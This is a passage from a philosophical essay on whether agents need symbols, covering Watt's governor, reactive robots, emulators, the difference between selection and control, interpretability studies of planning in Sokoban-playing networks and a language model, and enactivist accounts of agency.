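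Van Gelder used the governor as an example of how a mind might work without computing, much as people who thought that minds compute had used the Turing machine. He did not suppose that governors think. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (van Gelder, 1998), he put the idea forward as an open empirical hypothesis, with the slogan that cognitive agents are dynamical systems.

### Does the arm angle represent the speed?

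Bechtel accepted this description of the governor but thought the governor did contain a representation. On his account, one thing represents another if it carries information about the other for some user and has the function of doing so. In the governor, the arm angle carries information about the flywheel's speed, and the valve mechanism uses that information.

Van Gelder's main objection was that the notion of representation doesn't help explain the governor, since ordinary explanations of the governor never mention it. Bechtel replied that these explanations use the idea without the word. The valve cannot respond directly to the flywheel's speed, so Watt added arms that turn the speed into an angle, which a linkage can use. Anyone who didn't understand the governor would need to be told this first.

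Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between angle and speed does not by itself make one represent the other. Bechtel agreed, which is why his definition includes a user. Van Gelder then denied that there was even a proper correlation, because the arms lag behind the engine whenever its speed changes. But a representation can be wrong, and Bechtel borrowed an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan's account: a radiation alarm would still represent leaks if it had only ever given false alarms. By the same reasoning, arms at 52 degrees on a spindle turning 1.1 times per second misrepresent its speed as 0.9 turns per second.

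Van Gelder considered his deepest objection to be that the governor's arm angle and the engine's speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he thought too subtle for "representation" to describe. Bechtel saw no reason why a thing could not stand in for something that it is coupled to and helps to change. He seems right, since a sailor can steer by a compass even though every turn of the wheel changes its reading.

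*Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) suggests a different reason for the unease. People expect a representation to have its effect through the information it carries, but the governor's parts push and pull one another. Parts that act by force can also carry information, however. Isaac, in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, thinks opponents of representation rely too heavily on intuitions about the governor, and recommends comparing minds instead with the MONIAC, a computer that modelled a national economy with water flowing between tanks. Its parts also acted by force, yet its users read the water levels as amounts of money.

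The two sides disagreed less than their rhetoric suggested. Van Gelder and Robert Port accepted that the states and attractors of a dynamical system may be representations. They insisted only that the laws of change apply to numerical states and not to representations as such. Bechtel claimed only that the governor has low-level representations, and he left open whether planning for absent things needs higher-level ones.

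Rocha's argument hardly depends on whether Bechtel or van Gelder is right. If Bechtel is right, a fully coupled device has a representation, so representation does not require decoupling. If van Gelder is right, the device regulates an engine without any representation. On either view, the arm angle is not a symbol, because the arms themselves supply the force that moves the valve, while the cards in a Jacquard loom supply none. This is so even though an engineer could reverse the linkage so that raised arms opened the valve, much as a change of code changes what a symbol does.

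### Found or ascribed?

In a closed loop, Bechtel's definition needs its function requirement to avoid counting too much as representation. The flywheel's speed depends on how far the valve is open, so it carries information about the valve, and the arms respond to it. If information and use were enough, the flywheel would represent the valve to the arms. Nobody describes the machine that way, because Watt added the arms to regulate the flywheel.

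Watt's purpose may not be a fact about the governor. Barandiaran and Moreno, in *On What Makes Certain Dynamical Systems Cognitive*, quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that a maker's purpose is irrelevant to describing how a mechanism works. They extend this to selection, arguing that if a person selected cars for their colour, the cars would not acquire the purpose of pleasing their owners. If they are right, nobody could establish that the arms represent speed by examining the governor alone, though it might still be a historical fact about why Watt put them there.

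Other researchers go further and treat representation as something an observer ascribes. In *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020) described Watt's governor in terms of active inference, a theory in which organisms perceive and act to reduce the error in their predictions. They identified a model of the steam engine that the governor could be said to have, and derived equations for its "perception" and "action" from that model. They concluded that such a model is only an implicit description for an observer, and that virtually any system can be described as reducing prediction error. Being able to describe a system this way is therefore poor evidence that it contains a model.

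Goncalves defends the ascription view in a 2025 dissertation, arguing that the content of a representation (what it is about) is a practical tool for scientific modelling and not an intrinsic property of the system. This would remove the need to explain how a bit of metal or brain tissue comes to be about anything. In the dispute over the governor, van Gelder and Bechtel would then disagree about whether it helps to call the angle of its arms a representation, not about what the machine contains. Bechtel does well by that standard. If a stiff hinge held the arms down and the engine ran too fast, an engineer could explain the fault by saying that the arms registered too low a speed.

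The ascription view is a problem for anyone who wants to use representations to distinguish agents from other things without depending on an observer. It is less of a problem for the definition of a symbol, because two engineers who disagree about what a stored token means, or whether it means anything, can still test whether its effect depends on the machinery that reads it.

### A history kept in position

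The fish and the governor both have an internal state. In *Is an Embodied System Ever Purely Reactive?*, Izquierdo-Torres and Di Paolo (2005) asked what a simulated agent could do without one. They tested an agent with a reactive controller on two tasks that seem to an outside observer to require an internal state.

One task was to orient towards an object by sight when the visual field might be inverted from left to right. Inversion makes an object on the left appear on the right, so a rule that works with normal vision sends the agent the wrong way. The keeper from the coin example faced a similar problem, because its correct answer depended on the present coin and on one stored bit. A designer would probably have the agent find out whether its vision was inverted, store the answer, and reverse its responses if it was.

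The other task was to discriminate between objects. This also seems to require memory when one view is not enough, as when a small nearby object looks the same as a large distant one.

The reactive controller handled both tasks. To explain how, Izquierdo-Torres and Di Paolo studied its immediate response to each reading, and then how its behaviour developed as the agent moved. The immediate responses were fixed, so they could not account for the performance by themselves. But each movement changed the agent's position relative to the object, which changed the next reading. The agent's recent history of interaction therefore affected what it did, although the controller retained nothing.

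A simpler, imaginary robot shows how position can serve as memory. The robot steers towards any lamp it can see, and otherwise keeps midway between the nearest walls. A lamp stands on either the left or the right of the entrance to a corridor. Further along, a partition divides the corridor lengthwise into two identical lanes, which lead to different rooms. If the lamp is on the left, the robot steers towards it, enters the left lane, and arrives in the left room several minutes later.

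The robot's sensors give the same readings in either lane, and its controller responds to them in the same way. Only the robot's position shows which lamp it saw. The partition keeps it in its lane, as the walls between the hollows of an egg tray keep a ball in place. In Beer's equations, the robot's position could be one of the variables in e, which would place the memory in the environment.

Observers can also misjudge which tasks need memory because they tend to think of the strategy they would use themselves. A task requires memory only if every workable strategy for it does. For example, a robot with either normal or inverted vision could face an object by turning clockwise until the object was straight ahead. It would not need a stored bit or a history, because swapping left and right does not move the centre.

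Even agents that can store information internally sometimes keep it outside themselves. *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli* (2022) describes a 2015 experiment by Beer and Williams in which a robot had to remember a cue and then categorise a second object relative to it. The robot's neural network could hold information about the cue, but when the robot could move, it kept that information in its relationship to its surroundings. It arranged this relationship so that it could directly perceive the difference between the cue and the second object. Its neural activity retained the cue only when the experimenters prevented it from moving while the cue was present.

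This comparison is more informative than a single success because the same kind of controller solved the task in two ways, depending on whether it was free to move. It also suggests that an animal or robot kept still in an experiment may need internal memory that it would not need if it could move.

These results show that agents can't be divided simply into those that use symbols and those that merely react. "Reactive" describes the controller, and a reactive controller in a moving body can be part of a system whose behaviour depends on the past. By Rocha's standard of time scale, the robot's lane is a fairly stable memory, because it does not change while the robot goes down the corridor. Joslyn and Rocha also accept persistent structures in the environment as a source of decoupling.

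Still, memory of this kind is much less flexible than Shakey's. The robot cannot leave its lane to do something else and then recall which lane it was in. It cannot copy the information, and storing a second item would require another partition or some other feature of the world. It also cannot examine the right lane while it is in the left one. These agents can act on the past, which is one of the capacities people have credited to stored symbols, but neither task tested whether they can compare possible actions.

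### What the dynamics leaves out

A planet and its moon also fit Beer's pair of equations, because each continuously affects the other's motion. Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, limited the dynamical view of cognition to certain classes of system, but those classes then have to be specified. Van Gelder deliberately set that question aside and asked only how cognitive agents work. Barandiaran and Moreno object that the same dynamical patterns occur in chemistry and economics, so a model of the patterns cannot explain what makes a system cognitive. Beer, in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, later agreed that the bare mathematical idea of a dynamical system is too weak to be a scientific theory of anything.

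Barandiaran and Moreno look for the missing criterion in self-maintenance, but in another article they also argue that adaptivity requires a regulatory subsystem partly decoupled from the rest of the organism. The idea of decoupling is therefore not limited to people who believe in symbols.

Pattee accepted that coupled dynamics could explain fast sensorimotor skill, although he noted in 2001 that dynamical models had not yet accounted for the speed and complexity of real animals' behavior. He also expected roboticists to say that organisms and adaptive robots have no fundamental physical difference with respect to such skill. He objected that skill is only one aspect of life. Nobody had a model, based on dynamics alone, of how organisms reproduce reliably and keep evolving new sense organs and limbs.

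In the 1960s he had tried to build one, experimenting with automata that generated and copied simulated chain molecules, but he found that their capacity to evolve was very limited. He came to think that all such schemes faced a dilemma. Organising by fixed internal rules limits how complex the results can become, but if the environment supplies something new, descendants cannot reliably reproduce it without a symbolic memory from which to reconstruct it.

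The corridor robot illustrates the second half. Its position records which lamp it saw, but an identical robot built in a workshop would not have that record. The builders would have to put the copy in the same lane or write down which lane to use.

The dynamical experiments give Pattee some support. Beer's agent used no symbols to catch circles, but a genetic algorithm had produced its network. Such an algorithm stores each candidate network's settings as a list that it can copy and alter without running the network. The agent got its skill through a symbolic memory, as an insect does through its DNA. In both cases, that memory lies outside the loop that controls moment-to-moment behaviour.

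Pattee's account of heredity may explain how agents come to exist, but it need not explain how they act. Someone could accept all of it and still regard an insect landing on a twig as an agent that steers without symbols. Rocha would need a further argument to rule this out, because the insect does not use its genes to search for a place to land.

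## Does comparing possible actions require symbols?

An agent that compares possible actions has to examine some that it will never perform, which the corridor robot could not do. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, gave the classic version of the claim that comparing actions this way requires symbols. Their hypothesis, which Rocha and Hordijk quote, is that physical symbol systems, and only they, are capable of general intelligent action. A physical symbol system contains patterns that combine into expressions, and processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. Shakey's planner and its stored statements are an example.

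The hypothesis is about general intelligence, so a narrower machine that compared actions without symbols would not refute it. But such a machine would undermine Rocha's use of symbols to define agency.

### Standing in for something absent

Haugeland's definition of a representation, from 1991, makes no mention of a code. Facchin, in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, sets it out as three conditions:

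- The system coordinates its behaviour with something that is not reliably present.
- It does so by having something else stand in for the absent thing.
- The stand-in belongs to a general representational scheme.

Shakey's statement about a door meets all three conditions for being a representation. The door may be out of view, the planner uses the statement in place of the door, and the same notation can describe any other door. Facchin objects that the third condition is circular because it uses the idea of a representational scheme to define representation.

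Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, used this definition in a reply to Brooks, Beer and van Gelder. They accepted that some robots and governors work without representations, but argued that in those cases the environment always supplies a signal that can guide behaviour. They called a task "representation-hungry" if it concerns something absent or merely possible, or something abstract whose physical signs have little in common. Facchin's example of the abstract kind is the class of the pope's belongings, since his ring looks nothing like his robes.

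Clark and Toribio give an example from macaques. A high-ranking female often decides a fight, and she tends to support monkeys that groom her. Other macaques avoid contests with a monkey they have seen grooming her, long after the grooming has stopped and before any fight has begun. They can't perceive either event at that point, so something inside them apparently has to stand in for what is absent. Comparing possible actions is also a representation-hungry task, because none of the actions has happened yet and most never will.

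### A model that runs offline

In 1999 Clark and the philosopher Rick Grush proposed a minimal mechanism, which they called an emulator, for such tasks. *Computational Thinkers*, a set of Clark's lecture slides, introduces it through the problem of reaching quickly for an object. Feedback from the arm takes at least 200 milliseconds to become useful, yet people make what look like corrections within the first 70 milliseconds. The proposed explanation is that a circuit in the brain receives a copy of each command to the muscles and predicts the feedback before it arrives.

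Grush (2004), in *The emulation theory of representation*, develops the idea with a Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy readings. For a single quantity, it first predicts the new value from its last estimate and the latest command. It then makes a correction:

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

K is a number between 0 and 1, and it is higher when the readings are more reliable than the predictions.

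Suppose a controller in the heated room from earlier keeps its own estimate of the air temperature and updates it with the equation that describes the room. From 18°C with the heater on, it predicts 18.7°C after ten minutes. If the thermometer then reads 19.1°C and K is 0.25, the new estimate is 18.8°C. If K is 1, the estimate follows the thermometer, which Grush points out amounts to ordinary feedback control. If K is 0, the readings have no effect. K can take any value from 0 to 1, and it sets how closely the estimate is coupled to the room.

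Such a controller can also run its model offline, by setting K to 0 and disconnecting its commands from the heater. Starting at 18°C, it can predict the temperature over the next half hour with the heater on (18.7, 19.3, 19.9) and with the heater off (16.7, 15.5, 14.5). If its goal is 20°C, it then switches the heater on, having compared the two possible actions before performing either.

An engineer could build a thermostat that compares possible actions without symbols. The charge on a leaking capacitor falls in the same way as the temperature of a cooling room, and a steady current can raise it as a heater would. Two such circuits, one with the current on and one with it off, could simulate both outcomes at once, much faster than the room changes temperature. A third circuit would switch on the real heater if the voltage in the circuit with the current on ended nearer to the target. The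 voltages vary continuously and drive the switch directly, so the device uses no tokens or code.

Emulators can take other forms. Grush mentions a lookup table of past commands and their results, which would be much closer to a symbolic memory. He assumes that the brain has something more like the capacitors, with a group of neurons for each important variable, such as the angle of the elbow. Clark also says in his slides that an emulator does not need a general-purpose code and could be analog.

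Clark also describes a simulated robot, built by Mel in 1986, that moved among wire-frame shapes while a neural network learned to predict its next view from its present view and its latest command. Later the robot shut off its visual input and its walking but continued to issue commands. The network then produced the views the robot would have had if it had walked around a shape.

An offline emulator has only part of what Rocha wanted. The capacitors' charge is detached from the room during an offline run, but it changes constantly, so it is not a stable memory. Clark quotes Grush's definition of cognitive agents as those that can couple either to the real environment or to a model of it. This definition is close to Rocha's strong agency, but it doesn't require symbols.

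It is less clear that brains plan this way. Clark calls the step from smooth reaching to planning a speculation. In its favour, he notes that the cerebellum, which helps control movement, is active when people imagine moving. The emulator is better evidence that planning this way is possible than that animals do it.

### Does absence prove representation?

Degenaar and Myin (2014), in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, deny that a task requires representations just because it concerns something absent. They imagine a woman who walks around a sideboard in her hallway every day. After somebody removes it, she still walks in the same curve, perhaps because the lights are off. If she did not represent the sideboard when she was avoiding it, its removal cannot have given her a representation of it. Morgan's ducklings behaved similarly when they went through the motions of washing in a dry tin.

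They treat mental imagery the same way. If seeing something consists of exploring it, partly by moving the eyes, then imagining it could be a partial repetition of that activity. People who imagine an object tend to move their eyes as if they were looking at it, and making random eye movements disrupts the image. On this view, imagery requires representations only if perception does.

Clark had argued that to deal with an abstract property, an agent must turn the property's varied signs into a common inner state that stands for it. Degenaar and Myin reply that very different causes can have a common effect that does not represent them. For example, a piece of iron may move because someone pushes it, blows on it or holds a magnet near it.

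Facchin thinks that this misreads Clark and Toribio, who never claimed to prove that representations are necessary. They allowed that someone might find an unexpected explanation without them, and objected only that nobody had yet done so. (Facchin rejects their challenge for another reason. He argues that the information an agent needs is generally available in its environment, even when the thing it is thinking about is not.)

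A better reply to Degenaar and Myin distinguishes repeating an action from comparing two. The woman in the hallway has one habit, and she follows it whether or not the sideboard is there. Suppose instead that she is deciding whether to walk around a table to the left or the right. She might rehearse both walks without any inner picture of the room, but something about the rehearsals has to determine which way she goes, and it has to vary with how each walk would turn out. If an experimenter could alter the state corresponding to the left-hand route, as though a chair blocked it, and she then went right, it would be reasonable to say that this state stood in for the route.

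Degenaar and Myin allow for this kind of argument. They accept that other considerations might favour describing an inner state as "standing in" for something, and deny only that the thing's absence does. Settling the question requires looking inside the system and changing what is there.

### Selection and control

The distinction between selection and control in Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) makes it easier to state what to look for. A selection process can produce any option in a set, score it, and try another, and only its final output counts. For example, a program might test many settings of a neural network and keep the best. A control process acts once, along a single path, and every step counts. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile. An observer can consider other paths the missile might have taken, but the missile never produces them.

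Rocha's implicit models are a form of control, and his explicit models put a selection process inside a controller. Demski calls this the best way people know to build very powerful controllers. A chess program examines many moves and plays one. Shakey selected a route on its map and then had to control its wheels in a real room, where its success depended on the map's accuracy.

The two distinctions do not match exactly. A guided missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and calculate its course from a formula. It uses a representation to look ahead, as in an explicit model, but it calculates only one course. Natural selection works on many real organisms, so it selects among options without representing them beforehand. Selection, as Demski describes it, does not require symbols.

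Demski also found it hard to say exactly where the line between selection and control is. Getting a perfect score for each option, one criterion he considered, doesn't separate them, because many search programs work with rough scores and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. Control also doesn't require earlier choices to affect later ones. When a gambler faces a row of slot machines with fixed odds, each machine is as good after a pull as before it, but Demski still regards this as control because every pull costs or earns money.

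Searching also involves choosing which option to examine next, and time spent on a poor option can't be recovered, so every efficient search contains a control problem. Demski came to suspect that "selection" and "control" may describe ways of analysing a system rather than kinds of system. Even so, his account of selection suggests looking inside a machine for several options, some way of ranking them, and an effect of the ranking on what the machine does.

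### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a neural network that had learned the game by trial and error over 250 million steps. Its designers gave it no model of the game's rules and no search program.

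The network has three layers. Each layer holds a grid that matches the board, with 32 values (channels) for each square. All three layers update three times before each move, and each update combines values from nearby squares.

Bush and colleagues first used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a particular fact from a network's internal values. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Also giving them the values for neighbouring squares helped very little, so the network keeps its information about a square at the matching position in its grid.

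A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the values. They designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" along the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. For comparison, they added patterns of a similar size from untrained probes. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the network solved the level by the long route.

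| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's route, untrained probe | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, untrained probe | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

These internal plans affect what the network does, but the experiment does not show that the network compares them, because the researchers themselves suppressed one route and promoted the other. As evidence of comparison, Bush and colleagues relied mainly on examples. In some levels, the network first planned the obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one when the obvious route turned out to be impossible.

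They also made the network stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra updates. Its plans became better predictions of its later moves over these updates. Nothing on the board had changed, so the improvement came from the network's own processing. It even formed plans for boxes on boards with no player to push them.

Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, which is a reactive controller because it carries nothing over from one move to the next. If that result holds up, an agent can look ahead without lasting memory, as long as it finishes doing so before it moves.

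### Two paths at once

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined another network of the same design in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found direct evidence of comparison. They inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 as path channels, most of which they could label by direction. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the player will push it right.

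To test the labels, they erased what certain channels had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute those channels from a single observation. This reduced the proportion of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent when done to the 59 path channels and by 10.5 per cent when done to the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

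Taufeeque and colleagues also traced how a plan develops. The network starts short pieces of path at the boxes and the targets. Its connections then extend each piece square by square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it, so another path can form.

In one level the researchers built, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both paths appeared in the network at first, with similar values at the box's square. The channels for different directions inhibit one another, so the slightly stronger path soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both paths stayed active. The network had therefore represented two alternatives, and competition between them determined which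 one remained active. The researchers found the same kind of inhibition in four other networks they trained separately.

However, this competition evaluates paths only indirectly. Every move in the game carries a small penalty, so a shorter path is worth more, but the path channels do not record length. A shorter path usually wins because it connects the box to the target sooner, and the researchers used this fact to make the network choose the longer of two paths. In Demski's terms, the network produces several options at once, as a selection process does, but it ranks them by which connects first, with no separate step that scores each one.

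Something similar happens in a language model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The model writes one word or part of a word at a time, but internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active before it began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they added a feature for "green", the line ended with "green".

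So the model also represented alternatives that affected its choice. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that explanations of this kind hold only for the prompts researchers tested, whereas their own analysis of a network's connections applies to any input. The couplet is also a poor test of whether symbols are necessary, and Sokoban is a better one, because the couplet's alternatives are words and the model reads and writes nothing else.

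### Is a path channel a symbol?

The path channels resemble symbols in some ways. The Sokoban network has a separate place for each direction at each square, whereas Rocha and Hordijk wrote that neural networks have no explicit symbols and that any representation they have is spread across all their connections. Which channel stands for which direction is also arbitrary, since any channel could have stood for "right" if the connections to it had been different.

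The network's values work differently from symbols. A slightly larger value can determine which path survives, whereas a slightly larger hole in a loom's card would lift the thread no higher. The values also act on one another directly, extending some paths and suppressing others, while a gene's sequence does almost nothing until the cell reads it.

Like Rocha and Hordijk's cellular automata, the Sokoban network applies the same rule at every square, and patterns spread from neighbour to neighbour. Its choice also depends on timing, specifically on which path connects first. Rocha and Hordijk counted dependence on timing as a reason not to treat the patterns in their own automata as symbols. The network therefore compares plans that, by their standard, are not symbols.

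One part of the network works more like Rocha's memory, which is supposed to store items until they are needed. When two boxes must cross the same square at different times and in different directions, the network holds the second push in a long-term channel, where it does not compete with the first. Once the first push is over, the network transfers the second to a short-term channel. But the competition between the two paths took place in the short-term channels, so the comparison did not depend on the long-term channels.

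The Sokoban network needs quantities that can strengthen and weaken one another, and symbols are only one way to provide them. The network does run on a digital computer, which stores every one of these values as a pattern of bits, but this doesn't show that it needs symbols. A digital simulation of Watt's governor would also store the angle of its arms as bits, and that wouldn't mean the real governor needs symbols to regulate an engine.

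The evidence shows that a system can store a symbol without representing alternatives, as the digital thermostat does, and can represent alternatives that are not symbols, as the Sokoban network does. In Rocha's definition of strong agency, storing symbols and representing alternatives therefore cannot serve as tests for each other.

This leaves open how far a system can get without symbols. The Sokoban network sees the whole board at every step, so its task involves possible events but no hidden ones. Bush and colleagues consider it an open question whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in any environment. The network also stores its plans by attaching each push to a square, so it needs extra channels when two pushes in different directions share a square. A written list of moves could include the same square twenty times without needing anything extra. An agent can start comparing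 possible actions without symbols, though symbols may well let it compare more alternatives, or longer and more complicated ones.

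## Is independence what separates an agent from a controller?

If a machine can compare possible actions without symbols, Rocha cannot argue that an agent needs symbols in order to choose. But he also argued that any boundary between a coupled agent and its environment is arbitrary. He suggested that researchers might therefore do better to treat the agent as one more component of a large network, indistinguishable from the rest. The agent would be distinct only if it had syntactic autonomy, meaning an internally specified code.

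Stapleton and Froese (2016), in *The Enactive Philosophy of Embodiment*, accept much of this for robots. An engineer may treat one robot, a swarm of robots, or a robot and its surroundings as the system, depending on what she wants to explain. Stapleton and Froese deny that the same is true of living cells. Both are enactivists, who explain minds through the way organisms keep themselves alive and act.

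### A boundary that nobody has to draw

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) give the fullest statement of this view in *Defining Agency*. They observe that a pen, a lamp and a table make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every agent got its boundary that way, the observer who drew it would need another observer to draw theirs, and so on without end. They conclude that some systems must mark themselves off from their surroundings.

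The regress is not decisive, because a thing can act without having an exact edge, as a storm can flood a field. Their better argument is a test that makes no reference to observers. An individual is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. In a simple cell, chemical reactions make the molecules of a membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals concentrated enough to react. If either stops, the other soon stops too. The reactions also need sugar, but the cell does not make it, so the sugar belongs to the environment.

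A self-maintaining network of reactions does what Rocha wanted a code to do, and does it better, because two bacteria side by side share a genetic code but each has its own network. A thermostat does not maintain itself in this way. Its metal strip does not fall apart when the heater is off, and the heater does not make or repair the strip.

An experimenter can find out which processes in a coupled system depend on which, so Rocha was wrong that every boundary in such a system is arbitrary. But the experimenter may find a larger system than the one people call the agent. A spider spins a web, the web catches the food that keeps the spider alive, and the web decays unless the spider repairs it. Taken literally, the test makes the web part of the spider. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether features of the environment that depend on an agent belong to it, and they raise a similar question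 about tools.

### Asymmetry and norms

Individuality is only one of three conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set for agency. They also require an asymmetry, meaning the agent must shape the interaction in a way its environment does not.

They found it hard to define which side of an interaction is the agent. It might be the side that supplies the energy, but a gliding bird is acting even though the wind provides most of it. Or it might be the side with more statistical influence on what happens next. But when one person dives off a cliff and another falls, gravity and the air dominate both descents almost all the way down.

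Their solution adds a third equation to a pair like Beer's:

rate of change of S = F(S, E)

rate of change of E = G(S, E)

change in p = H(S)

S is the state of the agent and E is the state of its environment. F and G depend on various background conditions, and p stands for the conditions that the agent can change. The third equation applies only at certain times. Unlike the person who slips, the diver changes these conditions at the edge of the cliff, using a few muscle movements to go from standing on solid ground to falling freely. The first two equations then apply under the new conditions.

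This condition does little to exclude a thermostat. In the heated room, the heater's setting was a variable, h, but a modeller could instead treat it as a condition that the thermostat alters. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that this choice is often the modeller's, so their second condition still depends on an observer, although they had removed that dependence from the first.

The last condition is that the agent acts according to norms, or goals, of its own. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of her tremors, but the tremors are not actions because they serve no goal of hers. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth serves the kitten's needs, but it is the mother who acts. A system must also be able to fail to meet a norm, so the law of gravity is not a norm for a planet, which cannot fail to obey it.

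Early cyberneticists called behaviour purposeful if an observer could interpret it as directed at some final state. Barandiaran and Moreno repeat Hans Jonas's objection that every machine would then have the purpose of running down, because that is the only final state that lasts. They look for the goal in the system's organisation rather than in its behaviour. Somebody chose the thermostat's setting of 20 degrees, and the thermostat would still exist at another setting. A cell has to keep its chemistry within certain limits to exist, and they regard staying within those limits as the cell's own goal.

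The view still has defenders. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, describes agents as systems in which norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria. But Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, finds a troublesome ambiguity in how enactivists define value and normativity. A critic can fairly ask why a cell ought to find sugar just because it will fall apart without any.

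Tomczyk points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that nothing in the three conditions requires an agent to be alive. Barandiaran and colleagues treat life as sufficient for agency, at least where an organism has to regulate its interactions, but not as necessary. A network of habits or patterns of brain activity could also sustain itself and have its own norms.

### Decoupling inside a living system

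A candle flame helps to keep itself going by melting the wax that feeds it, but it can do nothing when the wax runs low. In *Adaptivity*, Barandiaran and Moreno (2008) argue that to respond to such threats, a self-maintaining system needs a regulatory part with some "dynamic decoupling" from the processes that build and maintain the system. The part that detects and corrects a problem has to be distinct from the process that has the problem, so that it still works when that process is failing.

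Barandiaran and Moreno draw their examples mostly from the bacterium *E. coli*, which normally lives on glucose. When glucose runs low and lactose is plentiful, the lactose activates dormant genes, and the cell starts to digest lactose instead. They call this adaptive but don't consider it agency, because the cell mainly changes itself rather than its relation to its surroundings.

Swimming towards food does qualify. The bacterium alternates between swimming forward and tumbling, which points it in a random new direction. Chemical reactions compare the current concentration of an attractant with the concentration a moment earlier, and adjust the rotation of the flagella, the filaments that propel the cell. On average, the bacterium moves towards higher concentrations. These reactions are separate from the ones that build the cell, so they can vary without disrupting its construction. *Buchnera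 aphidicola*, a bacterium that lives inside certain insects, has lost most of its regulatory machinery because its surroundings hardly change. Barandiaran and Moreno count it as alive but not as an agent.

Nervous systems have much more of this decoupling. Metabolism builds and powers neurons but does not determine in detail what they do. A neuron's state is easier to predict from other neurons and from the animal's movements and senses than from the neuron's own metabolism. Barandiaran and Moreno add that muscles respond to the pattern of nerve impulses rather than their energy, much as a loom responds to the arrangement of holes in a card.

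Their decoupling is nearly the reverse of Rocha's. He wanted a memory that does not change with the interaction between agent and environment. The bacterium's detector is decoupled from metabolism, so it can follow the environment closely. To be useful, it has to change whenever the bacterium swims into richer water. In Rocha's terms the detector is coupled, and it works without tokens or a code.

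The lactose genes fit Rocha's account better because they are DNA, which Barandiaran and Moreno also describe as "off-line". The bacterium therefore has both kinds of decoupling. But Barandiaran and Moreno deny that the change the genes produce is agency. They do call the swimming agency, and the detector that steers it has no symbols.

### The bacterium and the thermostat

Enactivist writers often use the example of a single cell swimming up a glucose gradient. Cummins (2020), in *Zoom Out Camera! The Reflexive Character of an Enactive Account*, observes that the cell is formally a simple feedback system, not very different from a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile. The rule "tumble less often while the concentration is rising" would work just as well in a toy robot that followed a smell.

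Cummins is sympathetic to enactivism, but he wants its supporters to acknowledge their own role as observers. An observer has picked out the cell as a unit and described its movement as a search for food. Cummins makes the same point about the heart. Someone can describe its cells and their contractions without mentioning any function, and it becomes a pump only when an observer considers it as part of a body whose survival matters.

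Stapleton and Froese distinguish a cell from a thermostat by where its goal comes from. A thermostat maintains conditions that somebody else defined, whereas a cell's goal comes from the survival of a system that the cell itself produces. They add that if thermostats counted as agents, the term would be too broad to be theoretically useful. The cell also has something at stake, because if it fails to find food, its control mechanism disintegrates along with the rest of it. A thermostat can sit undamaged in a freezing room.

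But it is easy to give a thermostat stakes. Suppose that one controls a gas heater and gets its electricity from a small generator that runs on the warmth of the room. If the room goes cold, the thermostat stops working for good. The current, the flame and the warmth of the air depend on one another, much as the test for individuality requires, and the thermostat's switching keeps them all going. Stapleton and Froese could exclude this device, because they distinguish a cell, which makes new components, from a system such as a tornado, which presumably only rearranges existing ones. Barandiaran and colleagues would find it harder to exclude, because they do not restrict autonomy to systems with a metabolism.

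Bacteria are also hard to classify as agents or controllers. Stapleton and Froese deny that a movement is an action if the subsystem driving it is not properly connected to the rest of the organism. Their example is chemotaxis (swimming along a chemical gradient) that does not depend on metabolism. The bacterium that Barandiaran and colleagues classify as an agent has chemotaxis that does depend on metabolism. Yet Barandiaran and Moreno describe the chemotactic pathways of *E. coli* as independent of the basic metabolic cycle. If a bacterium swam just as readily towards a chemical it could not digest, its detector would work much like a thermostat.

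A regulator therefore has to be separate enough from the rest of the organism to control it, but connected enough to be part of the organism. None of these papers specifies how much separation or connection is required. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that they have not settled the status of reflexes, which help an organism survive but operate independently of the rest of it.

### If the heater cooled the room

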